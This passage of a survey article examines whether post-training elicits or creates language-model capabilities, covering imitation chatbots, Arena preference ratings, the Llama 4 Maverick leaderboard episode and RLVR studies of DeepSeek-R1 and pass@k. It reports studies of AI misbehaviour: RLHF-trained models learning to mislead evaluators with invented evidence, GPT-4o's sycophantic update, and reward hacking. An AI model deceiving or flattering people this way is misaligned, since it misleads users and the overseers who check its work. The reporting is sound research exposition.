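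Program length also excludes the work of finding the program. For mathematics, Vergara-Browne and colleagues could use 395,000 training examples to find it, but they count only the length of the finished program. Li and Liu's test of accessible support allows only a finite search budget, so an ability that a 500-byte prompt elicits may still count as inaccessible to anyone who doesn't know the prompt.

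The finding about post-training needs the most care, because training on a task moves information from the program into the weights. That should shorten the program whether training brings out an old skill or teaches a new one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data for both models in this comparison included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, so they ran two further tasks. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and no program they found for the pretrained version matched the higher score. A better program may exist, since the program lengths they report are only upper limits, but nobody has yet shown that the pretrained model could achieve the whole gain without post-training.

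### When tuning is no longer small

The hypothesis dates from a time when tuning was a brief final step. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, argue that it no longer fits, because post-training now uses hundreds of billions of tokens, as many as GPT-3's entire pretraining. To test how much such data can teach by itself, they fine-tuned randomly initialized models, without pretraining, on either 3.2 million mathematics problems or 2.6 million programming problems, all with answers.

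Without pretraining, a tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, and a 14-billion-parameter one scored 51% on LiveCodeBench. These models should have failed if tuning only brought out what pretraining had put in. Pretrained models with the same tuning scored 8 to 20 points higher. At 1.5 billion parameters, for example, the scores on a set of 500 competition problems were 74% without pretraining and 90% with it.

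The experiment shows that supervised tuning on this scale can create a capability, since a random network has none to elicit. The effect of the same data on a pretrained model is less certain, because that model may reach similar answers largely by using what it has already learned. The models without pretraining were also tested only on the kind of problem they had trained on. The results of Hassid and colleagues are therefore a strong reason not to extend LIMA's lesson from 1,000 examples to several million, but no reason to doubt that LIMA's knowledge of history or cooking came from its base model.

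## Imitation chatbots and preference leaderboards: gains that raters see and tests do not

People wrote most of LIMA's 1,000 examples. Other groups in 2023 used answers from OpenAI's models, which were cheaper to collect. Alpaca was Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on 52,000 such examples, and Vicuna was a LLaMA tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Vicuna's developers reported that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) recount that many people in the industry then expected closed models to lose their advantage soon.

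### Copying ChatGPT

To test that expectation, Gudibande and colleagues tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT dialogues that users had shared. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The team left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge the answers reliably.

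Scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving did not improve, and some fell as the team added more imitation data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Base model | No tuning | Tuned on broad ChatGPT dialogues | Tuned on 6,000 short factual answers from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
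| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The drop in the third column probably overstates any loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, and a model that has learned to chat may give the right name in the middle of a paragraph. For the same reason, some of the gain in the last column may come from learning to answer briefly. The flat MMLU scores are harder to explain this way, since answers on that test are single letters.

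The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily tuned version 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. When asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

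Style is easier to copy than knowledge because almost every example demonstrates it, whereas a particular fact may appear once or not at all. Gudibande and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's base model had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that imitation data a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data could hardly make up the difference. Imitation training may also encourage hallucination, because the model lowers its loss by stating the facts in the target answer even when it did not learn them in pretraining.

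A larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores, so Gudibande and colleagues advised open developers to work on better base models. They said an enormous imitation dataset, closer in scale to pretraining, might also work. The supervised stage of Olmo 3's Think model later gave this idea some support.

### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS opened in 2023, runs blind comparisons on a much larger scale. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names.

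To turn votes into ratings, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the formula behind InstructGPT's reward model. Here each language model has a single rating, *R*, and the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of votes, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. A logistic regression finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

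Only differences between ratings are meaningful, which is a strength when voters' standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters had become harder to satisfy. In fourteen pairs that they judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But voters still agreed about which model was better, as the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

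### Length, formatting and tone

Voters may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it is long and neatly laid out, and a plain rating does not distinguish the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds measures of style to the regression:

*P*(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·*z*).

β is a model's strength on the log-odds scale, *z* measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is the estimated effect of that difference. For length, *z* is the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum, rescaled so that its standard deviation is one. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens matter a great deal when the other answer has 20 tokens and very little when it has 500. Three more terms count headers, list items and bold text.

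LMSYS estimated a coefficient γ of 0.249 for length and only 0.02 to 0.03 for each kind of formatting. When two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time instead of 50%, equivalent to roughly 43 rating points. After LMSYS controlled for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

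These estimates come from observed votes, not from an experiment that varied only length. LMSYS acknowledges that a longer answer may also be better, for example when it explains the reasoning behind a solution. The correction can then discount improvements in content. It can also miss aspects of style that nobody measured.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons, but in the full regression the coefficients were far smaller for tone than for length, and practically zero for emojis. Much of the apparent advantage of a cheerful tone may therefore come from other qualities of the models that use it.

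The coefficients also vary between arenas, so they don't reflect a fixed human preference. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two smaller arenas with newer models. In the first, list items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17). In the second, length had the largest coefficient (0.39) and bold text had no measurable effect. Each arena had only about a thousand usable votes, so some of this variation is noise.

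### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, the second highest on the site. Meta disclosed in its documentation that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported. The public could not download that version, and Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that this made the score "completely worthless to me".

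LMArena replied that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena then tightened its policy and published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

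The experimental version dropped from second place to fifth under style control, while the released version entered the leaderboard at 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The two versions presumably shared a base model, so nearly all of the gap would come from post-training. The style features that the control counts explain only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from tone, or from the experimental version being more helpful in conversation. The Decoder also warns that score differences between neighbouring ranks were often marginal.

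The released version did respectably on capability tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Format affects these tests too. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept "The best answer is A" as a valid reply, the score of Scout, a smaller model in the same family, rose from 36 to 43.

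### Private testing before release

Meta had tried many variants before it chose one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million Arena comparisons and counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before Llama 4's release. They argue that a company that can test many variants and publish only the best score will get an inflated rating. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

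Private testing can raise a rating in two ways, one of which is luck. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating would on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. This advantage is small, since a model with a 20-point lead wins 53% of the time, and it disappears as new votes arrive. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It says the figure of more than 100 points in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread.

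The other way is to select for what voters like. If the variants really differ, the winner will keep its lead as more votes come in. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model, but the model voters like best may not be the most accurate. Willison also objected that private tests with unpublished scores give companies a strong incentive to game the system, and that LMArena's first reply did not address this.

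Companies whose models appear more often also collect more prompts and votes to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't establish how people would vote. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but ArenaHard's prompts come from the Arena, so the experiment is still decent evidence that a developer can tune a model to that kind of prompt.

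LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment and said its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark a rating as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Singh and colleagues had asked for further changes, including a ban on withdrawing scores.

### Wrong answers that persuade

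More attractive writing does no harm if readers can still spot the model's mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they can. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned more if they were right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check it.

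The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs in a pilot study. Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the models were correct.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
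|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Without being asked to, the trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions, and the programming model wrote less readable code with fewer of the errors people usually look for.

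The conditions made deception easy. A 5,000-token passage takes perhaps fifteen minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were small, and the programming reward was a crude substitute for human judgement. The experiment shows that ordinary preference training can produce this effect when checking is hard and time is short. It does not show how common the effect is in commercial assistants, though many users and paid raters also read answers in a hurry.

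### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this update came to be released. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it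 trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts. It later described this decision as "the wrong call" and said that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the new reward, so the reward's role in the failure remains a plausible guess. The favourable user test is more instructive, because people can like each flattering reply and still be worse off after a week of them. A test that records only immediate reactions won't detect that harm.

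### How well preferences track capability

Preference ratings still capture useful qualities. A well-organised answer saves the reader time, and doing what the user asked, as the small InstructGPT did, is also valuable. Gudibande and colleagues consider imitation useful when the base model is strong, because it replaces expensive human examples. Their imitation models also became less toxic as they learned to decline some requests, like ChatGPT.

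Human ratings also correlate fairly well with tests of capability. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each tuned the same base model, and people compared the tuned models blind. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the human ratings and the models' overall progress on 12 benchmarks. With only ten models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. By this rough standard, human ratings correlate with capability tests about as well as the tests correlate with one another, although an average of 12 benchmarks should be easier to match than a single one.

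How well test scores agree with human ratings depends on the skill tested. WildBench, a chat test judged by a language model, correlated at 0.95 with the human ratings, but the model with the best score on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest came eighth of ten with voters. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) similarly reports that models' Arena ratings correlated with their overall skill scores, but only weakly with their scores for factual precision and deep reasoning.

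A correlation across models also does not guarantee that training for preference will raise capability. In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's own tuned version of the same base model, even after controlling for style. Benchmark scores hardly changed, and their changes had a correlation of −0.19 with the changes in human ratings. This is only weak evidence that the two are unconnected, because a real connection could easily go undetected with ten models and such small benchmark changes.

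The model that gained the most went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Sixty-one tokens is only two or three sentences, too little for many questions, so the longer answers may well have been better. Another model lost 18 points of its benchmark progress, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs required. It also gave more harmful help on a safety test, raising its score from 2.6 to 24.5.

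Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models by the factual accuracy of their answers, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

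## DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

When people's judgements supply the reward, a model can get a higher reward just by becoming more persuasive. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program to check the answer, for example by comparing the result of a calculation with the known one or by running code against tests. OpenAI's o1 was among the first large-scale uses of the method, in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with scores similar to o1's, and described how it was trained. R1 had considerable influence on that year's research, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

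The dispute over elicitation moved to RLVR partly because the reward is more trustworthy. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that reading preferences are subjective and therefore an imperfect reward, while mathematics and code have answers that a program can verify. The question is also easier to study with RLVR, because a program can check 1,000 answers to a math or coding problem at almost no cost. To find out whether a base model could match InstructGPT within 1,000 attempts, raters would have to read 1,000 answers to every prompt.

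### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on V3-Base. The first, R1-Zero, had no supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek prompted it only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. A response could earn two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags.

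The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and an answer with reward *r*ᵢ received the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually needs a second network of similar size to estimate future rewards, but GRPO does not. Based on the correctness reward alone, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it scores nearly 4, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

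Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had a strength, β, of only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the comparison model with the latest version. With β this small, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds of a correct answer by *e*¹⁰⁰⁰ in the ideal solution described earlier, so the penalty did little to hold R1-Zero near V3-Base. As with InstructGPT, the practical limit was which answers the model happened to write.

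R1-Zero's average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over many answers reached 86.7%. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of such reasoning. Some of the gain depended on a higher length limit, since accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit at step 8,200.

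R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It started with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and other tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The table compares the results with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary assistant built on the same base model.

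| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1, first examples | R1, first RL | R1, 800,000 examples | R1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
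| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was far better than V3 at contest mathematics and far worse at chat, almost the reverse of the chatbots that imitated ChatGPT. A pleasing style therefore can't explain its mathematics score. Most of R1's gain in chat came in the last stage of training, which added rewards from learned preference models. DeepSeek used these rewards for only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the model gets worse.

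The supplement to the Nature version of the work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists the cost of training. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, creating the supervised data took 5,000, and R1 took 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. This excludes V3's own training, which DeepSeek had earlier put at about 2.8 million hours on the same chips. The added stages took roughly 5% as much computing time.

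DeepSeek attributes much of this success to pretraining. In the supplement, it says that V3-Base had seen a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the pretraining data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but it acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. AIME 2024 took place before V3-Base's knowledge cut-off of July 2024, so contamination may account for a little of the score. It can hardly account for the rise during training unless the training also made the model better at recalling answers.

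### The base model gets more attempts

An average of 15.6% can mean that V3-Base solved about a sixth of the problems every time or that it solved most of them occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this distinction in smaller models. For mathematics, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) to versions that other groups had trained by RLVR, using six test sets that ranged from school problems to AIME 2024. Each model made at least 128 attempts per problem, and 1,024 per problem on the two contest sets.

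The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

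The following table comes from one of their own training runs, on 2,000 competition problems. It gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
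| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Nearly all the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, by which point pass@256 had hardly changed. The later steps mostly improved accuracy on the training problems and lowered pass@256 on new ones by more than 4 points. This drop looks like a result of overtraining on a small dataset, so it may not be an unavoidable effect of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, three of which matched or very slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems.

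Both scores can be right. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 51% | 93% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer. With four or more attempts, the base model is better for someone who can check the answers and keep a correct one. The crossover shows that the model lost something in training, but it doesn't rule out that the model also gained something. Suppose the test had two more problems, one whose success rate per attempt also fell from 2% to 0% and one whose rate rose from 0% to 30%. The trained model would have gained a new solution, but its pass@100 would still be 50%, against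 about 68% for the base model.

An average can hide such a gain, so it helps to look at individual problems too. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved. These results support elicitation more directly than the crossing curves do, though the samples are small.

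Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, and found them typical of what the base model would write. This evidence is weaker because it covers two problems and the measure is an average over tokens, which a few unusual but decisive steps would barely affect.

### Why training can lose a solution

The ideal solution to the training objective never makes a correct answer less likely, and it raises the success rate on every problem where that rate is above zero and below 100%. The losses must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal.

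Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the loss comes from using small groups of answers. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 85% of the time (0.98⁸). Such a group has no direct effect under GRPO, but training on other problems changes the same weights and makes the model more likely to use its usual approach. The rare solution may become rarer before training can reinforce it. Zhou tested a remedy that applies reinforcement learning only to problems the base model has solved at least once in eight attempts and keeps the model close to its old behaviour on the rest. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO, which suggests that developers can avoid some of the loss.

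Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a related result about a simplified model. The proof assumes that a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies with the same probabilities for every problem, and that each strategy is the only way to solve some problems. Making one strategy more likely then makes another less likely, so any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. However, no problem would have to get worse if one strategy were at least as good as the others on every problem, or if the probabilities could be set separately for each problem. A real model can choose its strategy after reading the problem, so the theorem explains how RLVR can cause a loss but doesn't show that it always does.

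### Random rewards, better sampling and borrowed words

Some of the most surprising evidence for elicitation came from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, and Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often. The model often reasoned by writing out Python code and was more accurate when it did, and training made it do so more. Random rewards generally did not help Llama or OLMo models.

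*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that random rewards may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall answers from its training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It completed none in a set of problems published after its release, so it had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 questions in training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced reliable gains.

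Both explanations are kinds of elicitation, but memorised answers are weak evidence of reasoning. Memorisation also complicates the case made by Yue and colleagues, who used MATH-500 and several Qwen2.5 models. A base model that has memorised an answer may well produce it at least once in 128 attempts, which would make the model seem better at reasoning than it is.

Other researchers tried to match the trained model's results without any training. Karan and Du (2025) used power sampling, which favours whole answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. If one answer is twice as likely as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it sixteen times as likely. They reported results on MATH-500 close to those of GRPO. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported much smaller gains from the method with newer models. Power sampling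 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain, at least with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. RLVR therefore does more than make the base model's likely answers likelier.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the part of the trained model's behaviour responsible for its improved accuracy. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

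| What Qwen3-4B-Base did | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Wrote its own answer | 10.0% |
| Began with "Alright", as the trained model always did | 13.2% |
| Used the trained model's choice at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| Inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.3% |

One opening word recovered about a third of the gain. Since that word supplies no mathematics, this part of the gain is good evidence of elicitation. The 4% result is harder to interpret. Answers in that experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each, and using the base model's own most probable tokens at those positions helped much less. The base model could carry out most of the solution, but it needed the trained model to guide it. The failure of the "Wait" rule suggests that the skill lies in choosing when to stop and check.

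In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by adjusting a base model's internal states while it wrote. They report closing up to 91% of the performance gap with a reasoning model by doing so at only 12% of tokens. Whether knowing when to use a reasoning skill counts as a new capability depends on the definition. Under the accessible-support test, it is new only if the base model could not get the timing right within the allowed attempts. Qwen3-4B's base model apparently could, since with 256 attempts it solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

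### How often the curves really cross

Many published crossovers may be noise. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same answers, so if one model's curve falls below another's at *k* = 50, it will tend to stay there, and a long run of small losses can look more convincing than it is. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) introduces a test that requires clear evidence that the RLVR model leads at small *k* and trails at larger *k* on the same problems. Of nine public RLVR models tested at their usual length limits, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing so many models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. Some of the comparisons had little chance of detecting a small crossover, so failing the test doesn't prove that a model has none.

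Answers cut off by the length limit count as wrong, so the limit can change the result. At about 8,000 tokens, the trained model DeepScaleR hit the limit in 12% of its attempts, and the model it was trained from did so in 31%. There was no crossover at that limit, an uncertain one at 16,000 tokens and a clear one at 32,000.

Yang therefore ran a cleaner comparison with the longer limit, on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Each model made 128 attempts. DeepScaleR and ProRL, which have 1.5 billion parameters, fell behind their starting model between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss, and one of them, AceReason, stayed ahead of its starting model throughout. All the starting models had already learned to reason from R1's answers, so none was strictly a base model.

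The losses came from a small group of problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that the starting model had solved at least once. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems like the second, the trained models usually finished their answers but kept reaching the same wrong result. ProRL succeeded in only 17% of its attempts on nine such problems when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

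Yang's figures also imply that DeepScaleR solved about 12 problems that its starting model had missed in every attempt, ProRL about 11 and AceReason about 22. These gains are weak evidence of new capability, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail 128 times in a row about half the time.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A program that checks only the final number gives full credit to a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argue in an ICLR 2026 paper that this makes base models look better than they are at large *k*. They propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and they used another language model to check the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model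 trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts.

They also explain why rewarding only the answers can improve reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so it earns more reward over many attempts, even though the program doesn't check the reasoning. This works only if the model already reasons soundly some of the time.

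To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions themselves. Among the hardest school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid solution. On a filtered set of AIME problems, 5 of 6 did, excluding one ambiguous case. The trained model's figures were 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. These checks suggest that lucky guesses don't explain all of the base models' correct answers, but six contest problems is a very small sample. The automatic checker covered many more solutions but could make mistakes. Programming is a better test because code that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess, but the evidence there is mixed. Yue and colleagues found crossovers in programming too, while Yang found none for DeepScaleR or ProRL at an 8,000-token limit.

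### Longer and broader training

Another reply, from Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA in *ProRL* (2025), is that most of these experiments stopped too early. They trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Like DeepSeek, they periodically reset the model used for the penalty so that training could keep making progress. They reported the largest gains where the starting model had been weakest, including on some puzzles it had failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

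Results on such puzzles are better evidence of new capability than higher scores on familiar contests, but they don't extend to every task. The starting model could already solve all the graph-colouring puzzles described earlier within 2,048 attempts. In Yang's results, ProRL also scored lower than its starting model on competition mathematics at large *k*. Prolonged training can therefore increase the range of problems a model solves in one area while reducing it in another.

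NVIDIA's follow-up, *BroRL* (2025), increased the number of answers per question to hundreds after longer training had stopped helping, and scores began to rise again. This fits Zhou's explanation. With a success rate of 0.5%, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 8% of the time, while a group of 512 does so 92% of the time. But more attempts don't help if the success rate is effectively zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model gets no reward on the problems where it most needs to learn something new, and argues that a curriculum can overcome this.

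Reinforcement learning can bring a practically unreachable solution within reach by improving the steps separately. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time, even though training has only made existing steps more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument for RLVR as a source of new capabilities, and experiments on small models with known training histories test whether models combine steps in this way.

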